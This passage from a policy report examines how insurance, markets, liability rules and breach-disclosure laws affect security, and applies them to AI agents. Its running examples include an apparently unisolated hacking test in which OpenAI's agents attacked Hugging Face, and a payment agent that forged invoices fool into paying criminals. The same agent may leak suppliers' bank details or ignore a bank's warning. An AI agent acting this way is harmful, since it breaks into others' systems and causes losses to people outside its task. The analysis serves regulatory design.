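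There doesn't yet seem to be a comparable study of incidents involving AI agents. OpenAI was still preparing to list its shares when its agents attacked Hugging Face, so it had no public share price to fall. Google and Meta are listed, but so much else affects their share prices that the effect of an intrusion during a security test would be hard to detect. Private investors can ask about security before they fund a start-up, although they will mostly want to know whether a breach could put it out of business.

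### The best case for relying on markets

*AI Governance through Markets* (Tomei, Jain and Franklin, 2025) makes the most complete argument for using these pressures. Many companies hesitate to adopt AI because they can't judge its risks, so a supplier that can show its product is safe should gain customers. Insurance, audits, purchasing standards and investors' checks help suppliers show this. They also partly enforce themselves, because a careless supplier loses money even if no inspector catches it. Some AI suppliers already promise to cover customers' legal losses without limit to keep selling, which gives them a direct interest in preventing those losses.

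They express a buyer's choice with a simple formula:

risk-adjusted value = E(X) − λσ(X)

Suppose a buyer values an AI agent at E(X) − λσ(X), where E(X) is the expected return, σ(X) measures how widely the return could vary, and λ is how much the buyer dislikes that uncertainty. One agent has an expected return of €100,000 and a spread of €80,000, while a better-protected one has an expected return of €90,000 and a spread of €20,000. If λ is 0.5, the first is worth €60,000 to the buyer and the second €80,000, so the buyer chooses the safer agent even without regulation. If enthusiasm for AI lowers λ to 0.1, the values become €92,000 and €88,000, and the buyer chooses the riskier agent.

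Tomei and colleagues define E(X) in the formula as the buyer's private return, so it leaves out harm to others unless someone adds it. If the riskier agent also caused €50,000 of expected losses to strangers, neither result would change. Tomei and colleagues don't claim that market forces alone can protect society, and they want standard disclosures about AI systems so that insurers and buyers can compare them.

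CNAS expects corporate customers to want safe AI more than consumers do, because they have reputations and legal duties to protect. If businesses turn out to be the most profitable customers, developers could compete on safety. But buyers' wishes may not reach developers, partly because businesses have few ways to compare products. Developers publish "model cards" describing their models' abilities and risks, but these vary between companies and are written mainly for technical readers. Safeguards are also costly to run. CNAS cites reports that they use 5% to 16% of the computing power needed to operate leading models, so a competitor that skips them can charge less, and its customers may not notice that they are missing.

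CNAS wants governments to make market pressure work better, because it thinks detailed technical rules would quickly go out of date. It recommends clearer disclosure, independent certification bodies, support for insurance, and laws that set in advance how liability is divided between the model's developer, the company that builds a product on it and the user. It would also require developers to tell the government about certain severe risks, even in models they never sell. Customers can't put pressure on developers over such models, which include the one behind most of the Hugging Face attack.

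CNAS focuses mainly on American national security, so its paper barely covers everyday controls such as an agent's permissions. But its reasoning about liability applies to these controls too, since the catering firm's accounting supplier has less reason to improve its tool server if nobody knows who would pay for a theft.

### People outside every contract

Even with good information, each of these groups acts on the losses that reach it.

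| Who applies pressure | What they take into account | Who can be left out |
|---|---|---|
| Insurer | Losses and legal claims that the policy covers | Victims who can't prove a claim, or whose harm the policy excludes |
| Corporate customer | Damage to its own business | People who buy nothing from the supplier |
| Government buyer | Its own risks, and the public's if it chooses to | People harmed by products it doesn't buy |
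| Shareholder | Whatever reduces future profits | People whose harm costs the company little |

The person an AI assistant removed from a gym waiting list appears only in the last column. No insurer would pay for a missed class, and the assistant's user was satisfied with the product. The catering firm's unpaid supplier is better off because it has a contract and can still demand its money. But if the agent also leaked other suppliers' bank details, those suppliers could have trouble proving which leak led to a later fraud.

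For the largest harms, Trout proposes compulsory insurance designed to avoid the weaknesses of ordinary cyber policies. Only a few leading AI developers would have to buy it, with at least about $2 billion of cover for named catastrophes, and they could not insure themselves through their own subsidiaries. Trout doubts that insurers would voluntarily offer much more than $500 million, so either developers would have to form a jointly owned insurer or the government would make insurance companies share the risk. There is a precedent in nuclear power, where American Nuclear Insurers employs engineers to inspect plants and bases its premiums partly on what they find.

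Such an insurer would have only a few clients and billions at stake, so it would have a strong reason to check whether a test environment was really isolated. But it would pay only for harm for which developers are legally liable, and nobody yet knows whether it could price an AI catastrophe. Trout warns against extending the requirement to every company that uses AI, because insurers would then spread their attention over thousands of small policies and do little to prevent losses. The narrow scheme would not protect the catering firm's suppliers, and the broad one would probably give them little protection.

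## What security laws and liability rules have changed

Compulsory insurance pays out only if the law makes someone liable for the harm. Banking offers some evidence of how liability affects security. Moore's comparison of American and British card fraud draws on Ross Anderson's research, which has more detail on the rules and on what the banks bought.

### Who paid for cash-machine fraud

Dorothy Judd, an American, disputed several cash-machine withdrawals from her Citibank account, but the bank insisted that she had made them. A judge ruled that Citibank couldn't treat its systems as infallible, because customers would have no way to prove otherwise. After that ruling, according to Anderson's *Liability and Computer Security*, an American bank had to refund a disputed withdrawal within 30 days unless it could prove that the customer was attempting fraud. In Britain, Norway and the Netherlands,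 the customer had to prove that the bank was wrong, although the bank held nearly all the evidence.

Anderson describes a British police constable who came home from holiday and found six withdrawals totaling £460 that he didn't remember making. When he complained, his bank had him prosecuted for attempted deception. It emerged at the trial that the bank had no security management and had never properly investigated these withdrawals or the 150 to 200 others that customers disputed. The court convicted him anyway, but he later won an appeal.

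In his 2001 paper, Anderson adds that American banks spent less on security than European ones but had less fraud. Many of them didn't buy security modules, which are locked-down computers that keep PINs secret from a bank's own programmers. According to Anderson's *Why Cryptosystems Fail*, at least 1,000 American banks processed their own card transactions, but only 300 of these processing centres had installed modules by late 1990. British banks did use them, and Anderson thinks they mainly wanted something to point to when customers complained. In higher-risk places like New York and Los Angeles, American banks used cameras, which could show who had taken the money.

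If Anderson is right, liability changed what banks bought more than how much they spent, which is another reason not to judge security by budget size. False claims cost the average American bank only about $15,000 a year, although British bankers warned that automatic refunds would bring a huge number of them.

This evidence has serious weaknesses. Anderson's 2001 paper states the difference in fraud without giving rates for each country. His original research relied on interviews with former bank staff and criminals, victims' statements and published work, and he did it while advising customers who were suing British banks. The difference may also have other causes. Anderson notes that in many countries losses stayed low until organised criminals took an interest in cash machines, and then rose sharply.

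### Britain's refund rule for payment scams

Since October 2024, British payment firms have had to refund up to £85,000 to most victims of scams that trick customers into sending money to a criminal's account. The victim's bank and the bank that received the money each pay half. The receiving bank's share matters because a bank that let a criminal open an account used to bear little of the loss.

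Frontier Economics' *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026) compared the first year under the refund rule with 2023. The value of scams was about 21% lower, a fall of £73 million a year. Banks had strengthened their controls, and many told the evaluators that the rule was an important reason. The largest falls were at the firms that previously had the most fraud. This pattern is consistent with the rule having caused the falls, but firms with unusually bad results also tend to improve the following year without a new rule.

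The rule applied to every bank at once, so Frontier Economics had no comparison group and couldn't measure how much of the fall the rule caused. Some criminals may have moved to scams it doesn't cover, such as those involving payments to cryptocurrency exchanges. Victims of investment scams often take a long time to realise they have been defrauded, so the first year's figures also miss many of these cases. The Payment Systems Regulator, which imposed the rule and commissioned the evaluation, nevertheless attributed the £73 million fall to the policy in its announcement.

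The rule costs payment firms an estimated £44 million to £56 million a year in fraud prevention, claims handling and paperwork. If it caused the whole fall in fraud, it saved £17 million to £29 million more than it cost. To break even, it must have caused at least 60% of the fall at the low cost estimate, or 77% at the high one. Frontier Economics considers its estimate conservative, because fraud would probably have grown without the rule and because the figures leave out victims' distress.

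The evaluation found no evidence that changes in customers' behaviour had affected fraud, although a common worry is that refunds will make customers careless. Only 24% of consumers knew about the rule. Firms rejected 3% of claims because the customer hadn't taken enough care (PSR, 2026).

The PSR had also tried disclosure, publishing from October 2023 how well the largest banking groups handled these scams. Banks used the figures to compare themselves with competitors, but Frontier Economics found little evidence that publication changed their fraud prevention or their refunds. Making banks pay for the losses seems to have had more effect.

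Using a forged invoice counts as this kind of scam, but the refund rule protects only individuals, very small businesses and charities, so a British firm the size of the catering company would bear the €60,000 loss itself.

### Laws that make firms report breaches

California was the first American state to require organisations to tell people when someone had stolen their personal data. Its law took effect in 2003, and by 2018 every state had a similar law. Supporters expected that people could then protect themselves, for example by blocking new credit in their name, and that firms would improve their security to avoid having to send warnings.

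Counting breaches is a poor way to test breach-reporting laws, because firms start reporting breaches only once the law requires it. Studies of fines under the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, have the same problem. The GDPR introduced larger fines and a general duty to report breaches at the same time, in May 2018, so a rise in reported breaches afterwards is weak evidence about whether the fines worked.

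*Do data breach disclosure laws reduce identity theft?* (Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti, 2011) used complaints that victims made to the Federal Trade Commission between 2002 and 2009. States adopted disclosure laws at different times, so the researchers could compare changes in states that had a law with changes in states that didn't yet have one.

Kesari (2024) illustrates this kind of comparison with two states. Between 2006 and 2007, complaints in Colorado, which had adopted a law, fell from 92.5 to 89 per 100,000 people. In New Mexico, which had no law, they rose from 83 to 87.5. If Colorado's complaints would otherwise have risen by as much as New Mexico's, its law prevented eight complaints per 100,000 people. A comparison of all 50 states is more informative than a single pair, which proves little.

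Romanosky and colleagues found that US state laws requiring firms to disclose data breaches reduced identity theft caused by breaches by 6.1% on average. An earlier version of the paper put the reduction at 5.7%, with an uncertainty range of 1.7% to 9.8%. The researchers found no sign that states with more identity theft adopted the laws sooner, which makes it less likely that something else explains the result. Stricter laws had no additional effect.

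Their data cover all reported identity theft, whatever the cause. According to the published paper, breaches caused up to 35% of known cases. If the laws affected only those cases, a 6.1% fall in the total would mean at least a sixth fewer thefts caused by breaches. That is a large effect for laws that mostly make firms send letters, especially since 44% of identity theft victims in one survey the researchers cite had ignored such letters. The laws may also have made people more likely to report identity theft, which would hide some of the benefit.

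Kesari repeated the test with data up to 2020 and a different method. For each state with a law, he built an artificial comparison state from a weighted average of states without a law, choosing the weights so that its earlier complaints matched those of the state with the law. He also tested individual parts of the laws.

| Provision | Estimated change in identity theft complaints |
|---|---|
| Basic duty to notify the people affected | −5.55% |
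| Firms must also tell a state regulator | −9.58% |
| Firms must also tell credit reporting agencies | −7.71% |
| A fixed deadline for notifying people | −9.32% |
| Victims may sue | −3.40% |
| Duty covers encrypted data if the thief could also get the key | −11.46% |
| No exemption for breaches the firm considers harmless | +4.91% |

These figures suggest that reports do more good when they go to an organisation with the staff and authority to act on them. But the results varied a lot between states, and the percentages can't be added together because they come from different groups of states. Despite the 5.55% estimate, Kesari concludes that there is little evidence for the basic duty. He also describes one study that linked deadlines and encryption rules to more identity theft, and another that found no effect on identity theft or the number of reported breaches. The evidence shows at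 most that these laws may have helped a little and that their details probably matter.

### Whether customers punish a breached firm

*Sound and Fury, Signifying Nothing?* (Hydari, Liang and Telang, 2024) tested whether firms have reason to fear losing customers after a breach. In September 2014 the public learned that criminals had stolen 56 million card numbers from Home Depot, an American chain of home improvement stores. Using data on debit card purchases at 302 of its stores over 20 weeks, the researchers compared 188 stores that had a branch of its main competitor, Lowe's, within three miles with 114 that didn't. If customers were angry enough to leave, the stores near a Lowe's should have lost more sales.

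Hydari and colleagues found no such loss, and they suggest that breach-reporting laws may therefore be ineffective. But their estimate for sales is very imprecise, and a rough calculation from the published figures doesn't rule out a 15% fall. Their estimate for store visits is more precise and makes a fall of more than about 5% unlikely. The comparison would also miss customers who shopped less at every Home Depot, regardless of how close a Lowe's was.

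The study still casts doubt on the idea that customers will enforce good security. The victims dealt directly with the company and often had another store nearby. The catering firm's suppliers have even less influence if its agent leaks their bank details, since most won't give up a customer over it. But a breach has costs besides lost customers. Home Depot warned investors about legal claims and repairs, and both could give a company reason to improve its security even if sales held up.

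### Reports to investors and rules for connected devices

In July 2023 the SEC adopted rules that require listed companies to disclose a serious cyber incident within four business days of deciding that it matters to investors. Companies must also describe each year how they manage cyber risk. Moore criticizes the agency's approach to disclosure because, without a standard format, companies write long, legalistic, self-flattering accounts that are hard to compare. He contrasts these with the public US register of toxic pollution, where companies report what they released in a fixed format. Pollution fell after the register began, although the law that created it set no penalties for polluting.

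Because these rules cover only what matters to investors, a large company would probably not need to report that its AI agent had leaked the bank details of 200 small suppliers.

Britain regulates consumer devices such as cameras and smart speakers more directly. Since April 2024, it has barred manufacturers from selling them with the same default password on every unit. Manufacturers must also provide a contact for reporting flaws and state how long they will supply security updates. The maximum fine is £10 million or 4% of worldwide revenue, whichever is higher. The rules address an externality, because hijacked devices can harm people other than their owners. Moore describes how attackers caused such harm with Mirai, a network of more than 100,000 cameras and other devices they had taken over.

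Researchers could test the password rule by scanning the internet for devices that still accept a default password, and comparing British addresses with those in countries without the rule. This comparison would understate the rule's effect, because a manufacturer that fixes a camera for Britain will often sell the same camera everywhere.

### Laws that apply to AI security

Four laws in the EU and the United States impose security duties on AI developers or software makers. The dates and penalties below are the ones legislators originally adopted or, for New York, agreed to when the governor signed the law.

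| Law | Who must comply | Main security duties | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Developers of the most capable general models, from August 2025; providers of "high-risk" systems, from August 2026 | Protect the model and the computers it runs on; make high-risk systems resistant to attack | €15 million or 3% of worldwide revenue, whichever is higher |
| EU Cyber Resilience Act | Makers of software and connected products sold in the EU | Report actively exploited flaws, from September 2026; secure default settings and updates, from December 2027 | €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide revenue, whichever is higher |
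| California's SB 53 | Developers of very large models, with most duties for those with revenue above $500 million, from January 2026 | Publish and follow a safety framework that covers the security of unreleased models; report critical incidents | $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act | Large developers of advanced models, from January 2027 | Publish a safety framework; report incidents within 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

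Of the EU AI Act's deadlines, the date when duties for high-risk systems take effect is the least certain. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing those duties to as late as December 2027, or August 2028 for AI built into products such as machinery. The Act gave the Commission the power to fine developers of general-purpose models from August 2026, a year after their duties began.

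Most of these duties do not apply to the payment agent. The AI Act's high-risk list covers uses such as hiring, credit scoring and access to public services, but not paying suppliers. Like the American government's rules for its own AI, the list takes little account of an agent's permissions. The two state laws cover a few large developers and focus on catastrophic harm.

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act comes closest to requiring AI agents to hold every payment to a changed bank account. Companies that sell agents in the EU as software that customers install will have to ship them with secure default settings, which could include such a hold. The Act may not cover agents that customers use only as an online service, and it doesn't stop customers from switching the protection off.

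California's law mostly requires disclosure. Developers choose their own protections but must describe them publicly and follow them, so the state can enforce promises that used to be voluntary. The law defines a critical incident mostly by death, injury or a greater risk of catastrophe, so it isn't clear whether an intrusion like the one at Hugging Face would count. California's November suit against OpenAI relies on older, broader kinds of law.

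Britain has no equivalent law for AI, and the code of practice it published in January 2025 is voluntary. In November 2025 the government introduced a Cyber Security and Resilience Bill to extend existing security duties to data centres and to companies that manage other organisations' IT. The bill would improve security at some of the suppliers that AI agents depend on, but it doesn't set rules for an agent's permissions.

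### NIST's voluntary work

In the United States, NIST, the standards institute, has done the most detailed official work on agents. Besides publishing its paper on agent identity, it asked companies and researchers in early 2026 how to secure agents and started an initiative on agent standards. NIST can't order private companies to follow its advice or fine them for ignoring it.

However, a customer can make a NIST standard binding by writing it into a contract, and the White House budget office can require federal agencies to follow one. State legislators can also reward firms that comply. An Ohio law from 2018 gives a company a defence against customers' lawsuits over a data breach if its written security programme reasonably follows a recognised framework, such as NIST's. This is a safe harbour, a rule that protects a firm from some liability if it meets a standard. It would be of little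 use for the payment agent until the standard covers AI agents specifically, because a firm can follow a general security framework and still let an agent change bank details.

### Four ways to regulate the payment agent

**Prescribed controls.** A law could forbid AI agents from paying a supplier's changed bank account until a person has confirmed the change with the supplier. The catering firm would spend 180 hours a year on these phone calls, which it should probably be making anyway. The rule would prevent the theft instead of assigning blame afterwards, and competitors couldn't gain an advantage by skipping the calls. But Moore points out that most security regulation checks effort, because nobody can measure security the way they can measure pollution. An inspector might accept a written policy as proof of compliance. A minimum standard can also discourage firms from doing more.

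A disclosure rule would require the firm to report the theft and, if the agent had leaked suppliers' bank details, to tell those suppliers so they could warn their own customers about forged invoices. Ordinary breach laws might not require this, because they protect personal data and many suppliers are companies. Kesari's results suggest that the report should also go to a regulator, which could notice that the same agent had failed at 40 firms. Disclosure wouldn't get the unpaid supplier its money any sooner, though.

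**Liability for harm.** Moore explains that economists would make whoever can prevent a harm most cheaply pay for it, even if someone else is at fault. For a forged invoice, that party could be any of three companies. The catering firm can phone its suppliers. The agent's maker can hold such payments by default for all its customers. The bank can check whether the name on the invoice matches the name on the account, as banks in the euro area have had to do since October 2025. But if an agent submits the payment, the bank's mismatch warning goes to the agent, which may ignore it.

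The catering firm already has good reason to prevent the theft, since it still owes the supplier the €60,000. Liability would do more to change the incentives of the agent's maker, which loses nothing when the agent is fooled. Dividing the loss between the two companies, as Britain does between the two banks, would give both a reason to prevent it. This approach would work less well for leaked bank details, because a later fraud is hard to link to the leak.

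**Safe harbours.** Suppose there is a 10% chance each year that the agent leaks bank details and causes €200,000 of losses to suppliers. The firm's expected liability is €20,000 a year. A set of approved controls would reduce the chance to 4%, preventing €12,000 of expected losses. If the controls cost €10,000 a year, the firm should buy them, and ordinary liability is enough to make them worth buying. If they cost €15,000, they cost more than the harm they prevent. Ordinary liability wouldn't lead the firm to buy them, but a safe harbour would, because adopting the controls would then remove the entire €20,000 liability.

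Once the firm qualifies, suppliers bear the remaining €8,000 of expected losses without compensation. The firm has no financial reason to spend another €1,000 on a control that would save suppliers €3,000. If suppliers can rarely prove their claims, the firm's real liability may be only €2,000, so it won't spend €10,000 to avoid it. A safe harbour therefore gives firms a reason to meet the standard only where they would otherwise face a realistic chance of having to pay, and it serves the public well only if the standard is well chosen.

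Legislators could reduce these problems by limiting the protection to punitive damages, so that victims still recover their actual losses. They could also require a recent test showing that the control works. In the catering firm's case, the defence would apply only if someone had sent the agent a fake invoice within the past three months and the payment had been held.

### Making AI developers pay for each other's disasters

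None of these designs fully deals with harm too large for the responsible company to pay for. Friedman (2025), in *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms*, proposes that if a leading AI developer causes a catastrophe and can't pay all the damages, the other leading developers should pay the rest. American insurers already have a similar arrangement. If one fails, state guaranty funds, which the others pay into, cover its customers' claims.

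If one developer causes €100 billion of harm and can pay only €30 billion, the victims go without the other €70 billion under the present rules. Under Friedman's proposal, competitors would owe the rest, so each would have a reason to worry about the others' security as well as its own. They might agree on common safety practices, pay for outside audits or share tools for controlling AI systems. Friedman thinks they could do this faster than a regulator because they have more expertise and can act immediately.

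One objection is that a developer will take more risks if its competitors have to pay. Friedman's main answer is that the developer would have to use up its own money first. He also argues that developers already take such risks at the public's expense, and that competitors would be better than the public at noticing and objecting.

Deciding how to divide the bill is harder. Friedman suggests basing each developer's share on measures such as computing power, the size of its models and its revenue from AI. These are easy to check, but they reflect how big a developer is more than how careful it is. OpenAI could have added a second barrier around its hacking test without changing any of them. A better formula would include the results of outside security tests, but the assessors would need far more access than most have now. Competitors would also need to see each other's security arrangements,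 which companies may refuse to share even if the law exempts them from the rules against collusion.

Friedman acknowledges that his proposal depends on courts finding the first developer liable. It is also meant only for catastrophes, so it would not help the owner of a hijacked account or the catering firm's suppliers.

### Objections to regulation

Businesses often complain that security rules mostly produce paperwork, and much of the evidence supports them. This is mainly an argument against rules that accept documents as proof of security. British banks, for example, bought security modules partly to win arguments with customers, under a rule that let the banks escape liability by claiming that their systems worked. Under a refund rule, such evidence is much less useful because the bank has to pay unless it can show that the customer committed fraud or was seriously careless.

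Rules can also go out of date. Friedman gives the example of a law that requires audits only for models above a certain size, which would miss smaller models that later became just as dangerous. The standard that connects agents to tools had five versions in 20 months, so a law that named a particular login method could be obsolete before it took effect. Britain's refund rule avoids this by letting banks choose their fraud controls. A law on agents could similarly require firms to prevent outsiders from redirecting payments, and let them choose the method.

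The burden on small firms is a more difficult objection, because a compliance report can cost a firm with ten employees almost as much as one with 10,000. Exempting small firms saves them money but leaves the people they harm unprotected. Putting the duty on suppliers would often be better, since a few makers of agents and accounting software can protect thousands of small customers by changing a default setting. The suppliers would pass on some of the cost in higher prices. Moore is unconvinced that open-source developers would stop giving away software if they could be sued over its flaws, because such software is already subject to liability when companies use it in their products.

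Moore also warns that a regulator can come to serve the companies it regulates. Officials often depend on those companies for technical advice, and large firms may welcome expensive rules that keep out smaller competitors. Security consultants may also promote certificates they are paid to help firms obtain. Certificates can mislead people. In one study Moore cites, malicious websites were more than twice as likely as good ones to carry a particular seal of trust. Publishing test results and letting researchers test certified products without the manufacturer's permission would both make weak standards easier to spot.

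Uncertainty about future rules can also discourage investment. When the Commission proposed delaying the AI Act's August 2026 deadline, a firm that had spent €200,000 preparing for it had reason to regret doing so, while a competitor that had done nothing saved money. If such delays happen often, firms will learn to wait. But firms also face uncertainty when there are no rules. The catering firm still can't be sure whether its bank, its insurer or the agent's maker would share the loss from a forged invoice, and a court might take years to decide. A simple rule on who pays, with a fixed starting date, could make it easier for the British organisations that were waiting for clearer regulation to start using AI.
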